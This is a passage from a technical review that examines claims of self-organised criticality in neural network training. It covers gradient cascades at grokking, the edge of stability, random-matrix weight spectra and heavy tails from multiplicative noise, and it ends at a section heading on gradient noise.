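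Katsnelson and colleagues judged the power law from the plots, without a maximum-likelihood fit or a comparison with other distributions. A mixture of Gaussians with different variances would be an obvious alternative, because it can produce Student's t-distribution, which is the form that the factor $(\lambda + g\delta^2)^{-\alpha/2\beta}$ takes when $\lambda$ is positive. With one image per step, easy images cause small changes and hard images cause large ones, so the variance of the changes is unlikely to be constant. They also did not push the network away from its final state to see whether it came back. The experiment shows a heavy-tailed middle range in the weight changes, but it does not show that the network is attracted towards a critical point.

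### Correlated units and a reinforcing feedback

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained three-layer networks on MNIST and linked any two units whose outputs were correlated above a threshold. Over about the first 100 training steps, the links multiplied and joined many units into one cluster. In small networks, the cluster later shrank and broke up.

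The susceptibility of this graph peaked near step 100. Liu and Wang interpret the peak as a continuous phase transition, like the appearance of a giant cluster as a graph gains random links. But they report that the transition gradually faded as the models grew, although it should have become sharper.

After 200,000 steps, the number of links per unit followed a power law over a limited range, with an exponent of 1.34. The sizes of fully connected groups had an exponent of 3.02, up from 1.97 near step 100. The weights, gradient noise and second derivatives of the loss were also heavy-tailed. Liu and Wang describe the final state as quasi-critical because its exponents differ from those at the transition.

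Self-organised criticality requires feedback that corrects departures from a balance point, but the feedback they propose amplifies them. Strongly correlated units receive large gradients, which strengthen the connections between them, and the stronger connections raise the correlation further. This reinforcement can produce heavy tails in the same way as other growth processes. Their simplified model, which mixes such reinforcement with random redistribution, does give a power law for the weights. Its exponent changes linearly with the model's main parameter over most of the range, as one would expect from growth rather than universality.

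They also draw a parallel with the brain. For each digit they extracted the smallest subnetwork that could still recognise it. Across all their training settings, the number of units in these subnetworks followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, like avalanche sizes in cortex. But a subnetwork is not a burst of activity, and larger models had larger subnetworks. The distribution must therefore depend on which model sizes Liu and Wang chose to train. ("Critical" is also ambiguous in this paper. It calls a connection critical if it joins strongly correlated units, whether or not the network is near a phase transition.)

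### The PLDR language models

*PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* bases its claim about PLDR language models on a different measurement. These models compute an extra matrix from each input and insert it into the attention calculation. The paper's order parameter measures how much such matrices differ between runs, relative to their average size. For the final matrix, it was 0.02 or less in the models described as near-critical, and 16 and 47 in the two described as subcritical. The near-critical models averaged 41 to 43% on six standard benchmarks. The subcritical models averaged 35.5%, barely above random guessing, and wrote strings of unrelated words.

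A small order parameter means that the matrix is almost the same for every input. This is hard to reconcile with a critical point, where the response to a small change should be largest.

The difference between the two groups may have a much simpler explanation than a phase transition. The models compute the matrix from $Q^TQ$, where $Q$ holds the query vectors. If $Q$ covers the whole training sequence, as the formula suggests, the matrix carries information about later tokens, including those the model is supposed to predict. A model that used this information would reach a very low training loss but then write nonsense, because no later tokens exist when it generates text. A constant matrix carries no such information. Computing the matrix from earlier tokens only would test this explanation.

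### Gradient cascades during grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but answers test questions correctly only much later, often quite suddenly. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, looked for a critical point at that moment. The method comes from a model of earthquakes in which an overloaded patch of a fault passes some of its stress to its neighbours. Here, gradients take the place of stress:

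1. Compute the gradient for one batch, which gives one number per weight.
2. Place the weights on the nodes of an artificial graph. Each new node in this graph attaches to two existing ones, with a preference for those that already have many links.
3. Call a node active if the magnitude of its number is in the top 10%.
4. Let each active node keep 70% of its number and divide the other 30% equally among its neighbours. Repeat with the same threshold until no node is active, or for at most 20 rounds.
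5. Count every activation in every round. The total is the size of the cascade.

Wang trained transformers of six sizes, from 6,635 to 115,003 weights, to add two numbers modulo 59. Training used 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. For each stage of training, Wang fitted the largest cascade to

$$s_{\max} \propto N^D,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. The exponent $D$ was $1.12 \pm 0.02$ before grokking and $0.92 \pm 0.02$ after it. Over this 17-fold range of sizes, the largest cascade thus grew about 24-fold before grokking and 14-fold after. Independent Gaussian numbers in place of the gradients gave an exponent of 1.00.

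$D$ describes how the size of a cascade grows with the size of the model, and is not the exponent of a distribution of avalanches. A value near one is almost guaranteed, because a tenth of the nodes are active at the start and there are only 20 rounds, so a cascade contains between about $N/10$ and $20N$ activations. Its size has to be roughly proportional to $N$ unless the number of activations per weight changes with the size of the model. A sandpile avalanche, by contrast, can stop after a single toppling.

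The cascades also run only on the artificial graph. Neighbours in it have no special relationship in the transformer, and ordinary training never passes gradients from one weight to another. A large cascade is therefore the result of applying Wang's procedure to a set of numbers, not a disturbance spreading through the network. Changing the shape of the graph altered $D$ by less than 0.4%, but Wang ran that test on independent random numbers, for which no arrangement is special.

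One control compared runs in which the cascades altered training with runs in which they did not. Around the time of grokking, $D$ differed between the two by up to 0.14. Wang considers this difference small, but 1.12 and 0.92 each differ from 1 by less than that.

Networks that never grokked are a more interesting control. Their $D$ stayed above one, and at epoch 100 it was about 1.75, compared with 1.02 for networks that later grokked. This suggests that the gradients contain some early information about whether a network will generalise, but the two groups covered different ranges of model size, which could affect the fitted exponent. In the networks that grokked, the crossing of one was evident only when Wang aligned the runs by the moment each grokked, and not in ordinary training time.

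In a companion study, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), $D$ rose from 0.90 to 1.20 in small networks learning the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so the jump in accuracy was not delayed generalisation. Wang considers direct power-law fits to the cascade sizes unreliable, because the sizes span less than a factor of 30 at each network size.

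Wang interprets the opposite directions as attraction towards a shared critical state at $D = 1$. But an attracting state should hold the system once it arrives, and both kinds of network crossed $D = 1$ and finished on the other side. The XOR networks finished further from 1 than they had started. Random numbers also give $D = 1.00$, so a crossing might only mean that the gradients were briefly as unstructured as noise by this measure.

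### The same probe in language models

*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang and Du, May 2026) applied the probe to two families of language models. Pico-LM has four models with 11 to 570 million parameters, and its developers released gradients for some of the weight matrices at 125 points in training. For five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, only the weights were available, so Wang and Du used the change in weights between successive checkpoints instead of gradients.

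The sharp crossing disappeared. Over the main part of training, $D$ was $0.988 \pm 0.015$ in Pico-LM and $0.996 \pm 0.009$ in Pythia. Pythia's exponent fell from about 1.2 soon after the start, but performance did not suddenly improve at the same time. $D$ did not correlate significantly with how performance depended on model size in either family (correlations of −0.10 and −0.11).

The duration of the cascades did differ between the two families. It grew as $N^{0.22}$ in Pico-LM, or about 3.4-fold from the smallest to the largest set of gradients, but barely changed with size in Pythia. Random numbers gave an exponent of about 0.05 in both. The difference between the families is hard to interpret, because the Pico-LM data are gradients from single steps, whereas the Pythia data are changes accumulated over 1,000 steps of an adaptive optimiser.

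Wang and Du also shuffled the measured values among the nodes of the graph, a control that the work on grokking lacked. In Pico-LM, the duration exponent stayed almost the same, so the probe's result depended mainly on the distribution of gradient sizes and hardly at all on which weight had which gradient. In Pythia, the arrangement accounted for about a quarter of the difference from random numbers. If the same holds for grokking, the change in $D$ could reflect a change in how heavy-tailed the gradients are, without any collective behaviour among the weights. Shuffling the gradients from the modular-addition networks would show whether it does.

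Wang and Du write that $D \approx 1$ does not establish criticality by itself. They present their measurements as inspired by self-organised criticality and do not claim that language-model training is an example of it.

### Which results show a feedback

| Study | Return from both sides of the critical point | Power law or heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Bornholdt and Rohlf | Yes | Avalanches not measured |
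| Landmann and colleagues | Yes | Avalanche sizes and durations |
| Levina and colleagues | Yes, if the synapses can become strong enough | Avalanche sizes |
| Vock and Meisel | Yes, through an added rule that lowers accuracy | Avalanches not measured |
| Katsnelson and colleagues | Not tested | Middle range of weight changes |
| Liu and Wang | Not tested; the proposed feedback is reinforcing | Correlations, weights and gradients |
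| *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* | Not tested; depends on the learning rate and warm-up | Avalanches not measured |
| Wang | Not tested; $D$ passes through one | Cascades on an artificial graph |
| Wang and Du | Not claimed | Largest cascade against model size |

Every study that demonstrates a feedback returning the network to the critical point added that feedback deliberately, and none used gradient descent for it. A simple experiment, not yet done, would be to multiply all the weights of a partly trained network by 0.8 or 1.25, continue ordinary training, and see whether the Lyapunov exponent returns to zero from both sides. The network should have no normalisation layers, because these would cancel much of the change. A return from above looks unlikely, because gradient descent alone moved Vock and Meisel's networks further into the supercritical regime. Gradient descent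 does regulate the sharpness of the loss without any added feedback, but the relevant boundary is the edge of stability, not the edge of chaos.

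## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

The sharpness of a loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches two divided by the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. This happens without an added rule, so it is the best candidate for self-organisation in ordinary training.

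### The threshold

Take a loss with a single weight, $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 a x^2$, whose curvature is $a$ everywhere. The gradient is $ax$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1 - \eta a)\,x_t.$$

The error shrinks only if $1 - \eta a$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $a < 2/\eta$. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.02, the threshold is 100:

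| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of the error after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 99 | −0.98 | 0.13 |
| 100 | −1 | 1 |
| 101 | −1.02 | 7.2 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 83 million |

A quadratic loss with many weights splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ diverges if any of these curvatures exceeds $2/\eta$, so stability depends on the largest one, the sharpness. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one, raises the threshold to $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.02, the threshold rises from 100 to 190.

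### Sharpness rises and then hovers

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) provided the first systematic evidence of how it changes. Earlier work had reported parts of the pattern, mostly in small-batch training, which is noisier.

In one experiment they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 1/300, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening, but it never reached the threshold of 600. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200 partway through. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But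 training did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 and the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones.

Cohen and colleagues found the same behaviour across many architectures and tasks. A small enough learning rate would avoid it but would make training very slow. In a VGG image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

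They also cut the learning rate after a network had settled at a threshold of 200, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at 300, so something besides the shape of the loss had helped hold it at 200.

### How oscillations lower the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, identified the restraining force. Let $x$ be the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature and $S$ the sharpness, which depends on the other weights. The loss then contains the term $\tfrac12 S x^2$. Its gradient with respect to the other weights is $\tfrac12 x^2 \nabla S$, so gradient descent moves them in the direction that reduces $S$. This effect is third-order because $\nabla S$ is the derivative of $S$, which is itself a second derivative of the loss. Although $x$ changes sign at every step, $x^2$ stays positive, so the small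 pushes towards lower sharpness add up.

Write the sharpness as $2/\eta + y$. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which ordinary descent raises it, and let $\beta$ now stand for the squared length of $\nabla S$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

These equations produce a cycle:

1. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
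2. Once it passes $2/\eta$, $y$ is positive and the oscillation grows by a factor of $1 + \eta y$ per step.
3. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the third-order term outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness falls.
4. Below $2/\eta$ the oscillation shrinks, the third-order term fades, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

Damian and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a standard predator-prey model. In their demonstration, which used a learning rate of 0.02, the sharpness reached 100 after about 2,200 steps and hovered there.

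Suppose that ordinary descent raises the sharpness by 0.05 per step at this learning rate, which makes $\alpha = 2.5$. A small cycle then takes about 140 steps. The sharpness peaks at about 104.5 if the oscillation starts at a hundredth of its balanced size, $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, and at about 106.6 if it starts at a ten-thousandth. The overshoot depends on the starting size only through the square root of a logarithm, so in this simplified model even very different starting conditions give events of similar size.

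Gradient descent continues to make progress in the other directions during the cycle. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it stays close to the path it would follow if it minimised the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. They assume that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable. The second assumption can fail. In a small transformer, Farid found several eigenvalues 5 to 14% above $2/\eta$ at once, although the curvature along the actual step equalled $2/\eta$.

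### Why the sharpness reaches the threshold

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stays near the threshold but not why it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches this with an accounting argument. If a step has length $d_k$ and $r_k$ is a suitable average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by exactly

$$\mathcal{L}_{k+1} - \mathcal{L}_k = -\tfrac12 d_k^2\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - r_k\right).$$

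Adding up all the steps leaves only the total fall in the loss, $\Delta$, on the left. Let $E$ be the sum of the squared step lengths. The average curvature, weighted by squared step length, is then

$$\frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{2\Delta}{E}.$$

The loss can fall by only a finite amount, so if $E$ grows without bound, the average must approach $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.02, $2/\eta$ is 100. If the loss falls by 2 in total, the average is 96 when $E = 1$ and 99.6 when $E = 10$.

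This holds from any starting point and does not assume progressive sharpening, but it depends on $E$ becoming large. When training descends smoothly, $E \approx \eta\Delta$, or 0.04 in this example, and the formula allows an average curvature close to zero. Litman's result therefore shows that a network that keeps taking substantial steps must do so near the threshold. It does not explain why a network keeps taking them instead of settling in a flat minimum.

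Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, found a condition for this in a two-layer linear network trained on one example. Many combinations of its weights fit the example perfectly, and the curvature of the loss varies between them. The edge of stability can occur only if the curvature is above $2/\eta$ at all of these perfect fits, because otherwise training can settle at a stable one. For an input of length 1, a target of 2 and an effective width of 1, the lowest curvature among them is 4, so the learning rate has to exceed 0.5.

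This suggests that, in realistic networks, small initial weights and large learning rates make training more likely to reach the edge of stability, which is what Kalra and colleagues observed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, separated the network's effect on sharpness from the optimiser's. They trained the same tanh network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers over a wide range of learning rates. After they corrected the learning rate for each optimiser's overall gain, the curves of final sharpness against learning rate were almost identical until each optimiser reached its own threshold. Progressive sharpening thus seems to come from the network and its data, and the optimiser determines where it stops. At high learning rates the threshold can be lower than the initial sharpness, and the sharpness then never rises above its starting value.

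### Period doubling and chaos

As the learning rate increases beyond the critical value, the sharpness in the one-example network alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight, and eventually stops repeating. This is the period-doubling route to chaos, known from many simple equations. Kalra and colleagues followed this sequence from a critical learning rate of 0.5 up to about 0.8, where training diverged.

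Damian and colleagues describe the edge of stability as far from chaotic. This need not conflict with the chaos in the one-example network, because their analysis assumes small fluctuations, and the chaos appears only at learning rates well above the critical one.

Two-layer linear networks trained on 5,000 random examples also showed period doubling. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, however, the sharpness wandered over broad bands, with correlations that lasted for many steps. Kalra and colleagues traced these correlations to the data, though one would also look for them near a critical point. When they replaced the random inputs with ones whose singular values followed a power law, the same broad bands appeared. This is another case of a network inheriting a statistical property from its data. The power law in the data cannot be the only cause of the bands, because nonlinear networks had them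 even with random inputs.

The end of the period-doubling sequence is a kind of critical point, with universal scaling constants. But reaching it requires tuning the learning rate to one particular value.

### Mini-batches and adaptive optimisers

With small random batches, the sharpness settles below $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, settles at $2/\eta$ instead.

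Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the gap by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations. Gradient noise keeps the oscillation going even when the sharpness is below the threshold. The oscillation therefore keeps pushing the sharpness down, and the balance moves to a lower value:

$$S \approx \frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha},$$

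where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the direction of greatest curvature. Halving the batch size doubles this variance and so doubles the gap. At a learning rate of 0.02, if the noise typically moves the weights by half the balanced size of the oscillation at each step, the sharpness settles near 94 instead of 100. Liao and colleagues report that measured gaps agreed with the formula in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

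The formula only allows the sharpness to settle below the threshold. Kalra and colleagues found that, with small batches, the sharpness could also end up above $2/\eta$ in networks with small initial weights and a parameterisation that encourages feature learning. In their experiments, noise dominated once batches were much smaller than about 512 examples, so a slow rise to a sharp threshold may not describe typical training well.

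Adaptive optimisers such as Adam give each weight its own step size, so the relevant sharpness is that of the loss after rescaling each weight accordingly. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports an edge of stability for full-batch gradient descent, Adam, AdaGrad and two optimisers that filter the gradient over time. But as the learning rate increased, the sharpness settled at levels that departed systematically from the standard formula, so the theory is incomplete even without batch noise.

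### Comparison with a sandpile

| Feature | Sandpile | Gradient descent at the edge of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drive | Units arrive one at a time, after all toppling has stopped | Progressive sharpening, which continues during the relaxation |
| Threshold | One at every site | One for the whole network, $2/\eta$ |
| Relaxation | Toppling that spreads from site to site | Oscillation along one or a few directions |
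| Tuning | None for the slope | None for the sharpness |
| Events | Avalanches of all sizes up to a limit set by the grid | Cycles of similar size in the simplified theory |

Gradient descent most closely resembles self-organised criticality in that it reaches the threshold without tuning. The engineer's choice of learning rate only sets where the threshold is, as the choice of toppling height does in a sandpile. The network also returns to the threshold from both sides. When Cohen and colleagues raised the threshold, the sharpness climbed to the new value. When the sharpness starts too far above the threshold, the loss jumps for a few steps and the network moves to a flatter region, where the sharpness may later rise again.

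Slow driving and fast relaxation are less clearly separated in gradient descent than in the sandpile. In the example with $\alpha = 2.5$ and an oscillation that starts at a hundredth of its balanced size, the sharpness rises for about 190 steps and falls for about 40. In small cycles, the rise and fall take equally long. Gradient descent also has no equivalent of the sandpile's pause between added units.

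The relaxation also has no equivalent of the chains of toppling that spread from site to site. At the edge of stability, a large oscillation lowers the curvature that caused it and does not normally set off a series of further instabilities. However, Farid's transformer has several unstable directions, so a more collective process is possible there.

### No evidence yet of a critical point

The threshold $2/\eta$ separates stable from unstable steps even for a single weight, so it does not require a phase transition in a large system of interacting units. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a loss with one weight and a curvature of $3x^2 - 1$. At a learning rate of 1.05, the threshold is 1.90 and gradient descent alternates between points with curvatures of 1.29 and 2.57, so the sharpness hovers around the threshold.

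The onset of oscillation follows one real power law. Litman shows that in two-layer linear networks the size of the oscillation grows continuously from zero, in proportion to the square root of the distance between the learning rate and its critical value. Magnetisation has the same exponent of one half in the simplest theory of magnets, and in both cases the exponent comes from balancing a second-order term against a fourth-order one. But Litman also proves that widening these networks does not change the onset. At a critical point, the transition should become sharper as the system grows, whereas this one is already perfectly sharp in a small network. Cohen and colleagues also found that progressive sharpening weakens as networks become wider, so a very wide network may never reach the edge.

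A claim of self-organised criticality would also require scale-free events, with exponents for size and duration that satisfy the crackling-noise relation. No published study seems to report such a distribution, either for excursions of the sharpness above $2/\eta$ or for spikes in the loss. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on a language model, has a histogram of when loss spikes occurred, but not of their sizes. The vast majority fell within the first 40% of training, which would complicate any fit to the sizes because pooling early and late spikes would mix different conditions. Wang collapsed the cascade-size distributions from six model sizes onto one curve, but those cascades ran on an artificial graph and were not instabilities of the optimiser.

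Loss spikes can also have several causes. *Catapults in SGD* (2023) links them to batches for which the learning rate is temporarily too large. The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which is closely related to the sharpness, fell whenever a spike occurred, as expected if the instability corrects itself. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a few tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of the height of fast spikes in language models. Leaving out as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but training converged less well. A heavy-tailed distribution of spike heights might therefore reflect the losses of individual tokens rather than a cascade through the weights.

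A better measurement would use full-batch gradient descent, record the size and duration of each excursion above $2/\eta$, and repeat this at several widths. The simplified theory predicts that excursions have a typical size, so a power law whose cut-off grew with width would be evidence against that theory and for a critical point. Small-batch runs would need a separate control, because random variation in the curvature could produce heavy tails by repeated random multiplication.

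### Stability over training steps and over layers

The edge of stability concerns how a small change in the weights develops from one training step to the next, whereas the edge of chaos concerns how a small change in the input develops from layer to layer. A network with frozen weights has no edge of stability, but it can still be ordered or chaotic. Changing the learning rate $\eta$ immediately moves the threshold $2/\eta$ but does not immediately affect how signals pass through the layers.

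The two are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. *The Map Behind the Flow* uses "supercritical" for curvature above $2/\eta$, while studies of signal propagation use it for growing signals. According to Wang, Ghavasieh and colleagues measured avalanches during training, but their main experiment used untrained networks.

The two edges are probably connected, however. With squared-error loss and a good fit, the sharpness depends mainly on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. In a deep network in the chaotic phase, gradients grow exponentially towards the input, so this response should be large and the highest stable learning rate low. Training also changes the weights, and therefore how signals propagate. This argument does not imply that the two edges coincide.

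An experiment by Kalra and colleagues suggests that starting at the edge of chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the edge of stability. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With an initial weight variance of 0.5, well inside the ordered phase, the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and hovered there. With a variance of 2, the critical value for ReLU in the usual scaling, it never reached that threshold, even after the loss had fallen below 0.00001. Networks with the same variance did reach it under a different parameterisation, which scales the layers so that wide networks can still learn features.

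Regulating the sharpness does not seem to bring signals to their critical point either, since gradient descent alone drove Vock and Meisel's networks into the supercritical regime. Researchers could test whether holding the sharpness or the Lyapunov exponent steady affects the other by tracking both in the same network while changing the learning rate partway through training.

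## Heavy tails in weights and gradient noise

In the simplified theory, the cycles at the edge of stability have a typical size, so they are unlikely to produce power laws. But researchers have reported heavy tails in the spectra of trained weight matrices and in gradient noise. The best-developed explanations for both do not involve a critical point.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N \ge M$. Before training, its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The weight spectrum consists of the $M$ eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^TW/N$. If the columns all had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the eigenvalues would all be equal. Random columns overlap slightly by chance, and many small overlaps together spread the eigenvalues out. In a large matrix with $Q = N/M$, their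 density is

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt Q}\right)^2.$$

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25 if the matrix is four times as tall as it is wide, and between 0 and 4 if it is square. The distribution has no tail beyond the upper edge $\lambda_+$, so an eigenvalue well above it is a sign of structure.

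Suppose that training adds a single pattern to the random matrix, in the form of a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, $\Delta$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge until $\Delta$ exceeds $(NM)^{1/4}$. After that it is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(\frac1Q + \frac{\Delta^2}{N}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

For a 4,096 × 384 matrix, the threshold is about 35, and a weaker pattern does not visibly change the spectrum. At twice the threshold, the outlier is at 2.40 and the edge is at 1.71. This is a continuous phase transition with $\Delta$ as its control parameter, but it produces one outlier, not a power law.

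### What training does to the spectrum

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compared trained networks with this baseline. In LeNet5, a small digit classifier designed in the 1990s, most eigenvalues of a 2,450 × 500 layer followed the Marchenko–Pastur law up to an edge near 3.5, and a few outliers reached about 25. In AlexNet, a much larger image network from 2012, the law fitted badly, and the eigenvalues had a long tail with no sharp edge.

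Martin and Mahoney arranged such spectra in a sequence:

1. Random-like: the whole spectrum fits the Marchenko–Pastur law.
2. Bleeding-out: a few eigenvalues lie just past the edge.
3. Bulk plus spikes: some eigenvalues lie far above the edge, and the rest still fit.
4. Bulk-decay: the edge dissolves into a tail.
5. Heavy-tailed: no Marchenko–Pastur curve fits well, but a power law fits the tail.

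A sixth state, rank collapse, occurs when excessive regularisation drives many eigenvalues to zero. The six states are known as the "5+1 phases" of training, but most of them are visual categories rather than phases in the physicist's sense. Only the step from random-like to bleeding-out corresponds to a known phase transition, which occurs at $\Delta = (NM)^{1/4}$.

They fitted the tails by the method of Clauset and colleagues. AlexNet's three fully connected layers had exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Across 24 layers from image networks and 82 from language networks of the time, more than 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4. In the image networks, a pure or truncated power law always fitted better than an exponential, a stretched exponential or a log-normal. However, the tails cover a short range of eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of AlexNet's first fully connected layer reach only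 about 30, so a tail that starts at 1 spans about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Martin and Mahoney trained a reduced AlexNet on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate, with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As the batch size fell, the spectrum of one layer went through all five stages in order, and test accuracy was generally higher with small batches. They conclude that small batches extract finer correlations from the data. But a batch size of 2 also means 250 times as many updates per pass through the data as a batch size of 500. Training accuracy fell once batches exceeded about 100 images, so the large-batch networks had learned less.

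Martin and Mahoney suggested a likeness to self-organised criticality because adjusting the batch size alone was enough to produce heavy tails. I think this is evidence against the likeness, because a self-organised system should reach its power law over a wide range of settings, whereas here the engineer has to choose a small batch. The exponents are also not universal in the usual sense, since Martin and Mahoney use "universality class" for a range of exponents rather than a single shared set.

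Martin and Mahoney were more cautious a year later. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), they studied more than 50 image networks from 15 architectures. They averaged the exponents of each network's layers, weighting each exponent by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. This average tracked test accuracy well within many families of similar networks. They named self-organised criticality as one candidate explanation, alongside two phase transitions from the physics of disordered materials, but wrote that they could not say which mechanism, if any, was responsible.

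### Power laws from random multiplication

The mathematician Harry Kesten described another candidate in 1973. Let a number $w$ change at each step according to

$$w' = A w + B,$$

with $A$ and $B$ drawn afresh each time. If the average of $\ln|A|$ is negative, $w$ typically shrinks when it is large, while $B$ keeps it from settling at zero. As long as $B$ is not too extreme, $w$ approaches a stationary distribution, which further steps leave unchanged.

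Let $G(x)$ be the probability that $|w|$ exceeds $x$ in this distribution. When $|w|$ is very large, $B$ hardly matters, so $|w'|$ exceeds $x$ when $|w|$ exceeds $x/|A|$. Since $w$ and $w'$ have the same distribution,

$$G(x) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[G(x/|A|)\right].$$

Substituting a power law $G(x) = Cx^{-s}$ turns the right-hand side into $Cx^{-s}\,\mathbb{E}|A|^s$. The two sides agree if

$$\mathbb{E}|A|^s = 1.$$

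This equation has the trivial solution $s = 0$. As $s$ increases from zero, $\mathbb{E}|A|^s$ first falls below one because the average of $\ln|A|$ is negative. If $|A|$ sometimes exceeds one, $\mathbb{E}|A|^s$ later rises without limit. Because it is convex in $s$, it crosses one at exactly one positive $s$. The density of $|w|$ then has exponent $1 + s$.

Suppose $A$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average of $A$ is one, so $s = 1$. The chance that $|w|$ exceeds $x$ falls as $1/x$, and the mean of $|w|$ is infinite. Yet $w$ typically shrinks, because a growth step and a shrinking step together multiply it by 0.75. Large values come from unusual runs of growth. A rise to 1,000 times the usual size typically takes about 53 steps, three quarters of which are growth steps.

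Now let the larger factor be $u$ instead of 1.5:

| Larger factor $u$ | Typical change per step | Tail exponent $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | × 0.74 | 7.2 |
| 1.25 | × 0.79 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | × 0.87 | 1 |
| 1.75 | × 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 1.9 | × 0.97 | 0.12 |

For $1 < u < 2$, the system is stable and has a power-law tail, with an exponent that varies continuously across the range. The power law disappears at $u = 1$ or below, where $w$ never grows by multiplication, and the stationary distribution disappears at $u = 2$, where growth and shrinkage balance. Hodgkinson and colleagues link this mechanism to self-organised criticality and describe it as acting in systems "on the edge of stability", but it doesn't need a critical point, since the system can have a power law far from the boundary at $u = 2$.

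### Stochastic gradient descent as random multiplication

Linear regression with a single weight shows how training can take this form. For an input $x$ with target $y$, the loss is $\tfrac12(wx - y)^2$, and one step of gradient descent gives

$$w' = (1 - \eta x^2)\,w + \eta x y.$$

Each randomly chosen example supplies its own $A = 1 - \eta x^2$ and $B = \eta xy$. With a batch of $n$ examples, $A$ contains the average of $x^2$ over the batch. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance one, that average has mean one and variance $2/n$, so

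$$\mathbb{E}A^2 = 1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\left(1 + \frac2n\right).$$

This equals one when $\eta = 2n/(n+2)$. At that learning rate, the tail exponent is $s = 2$ and the variance of the weight becomes infinite. The rate is 0.67 for single examples, 1.6 for batches of 8 and 1.88 for batches of 32. As the batch size grows, it approaches 2, the ordinary stability threshold for a curvature of one. Smaller batches and larger learning rates therefore both make the tail heavier.

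The data here have light tails, and the power law comes entirely from repeated multiplication. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, proved a more general version of this result that covers non-convex losses and optimisers such as Adam, provided the updates contract on average but sometimes expand even when the weights are far from their target. Gurbuzbalaban, Simsekli and Zhu had posted a detailed analysis of the linear case a few days earlier.

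The mechanism does not always produce a power law. If the inputs are bounded, a small enough learning rate keeps $|A|$ at or below one, and the tail is light. If one value of $w$ fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes at that value, so $w$ can settle there and the power law disappears. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly come close to this case. The theory also describes the stationary distribution at a fixed learning rate, but engineers usually lower the rate during training.

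### The dispute over gradient noise

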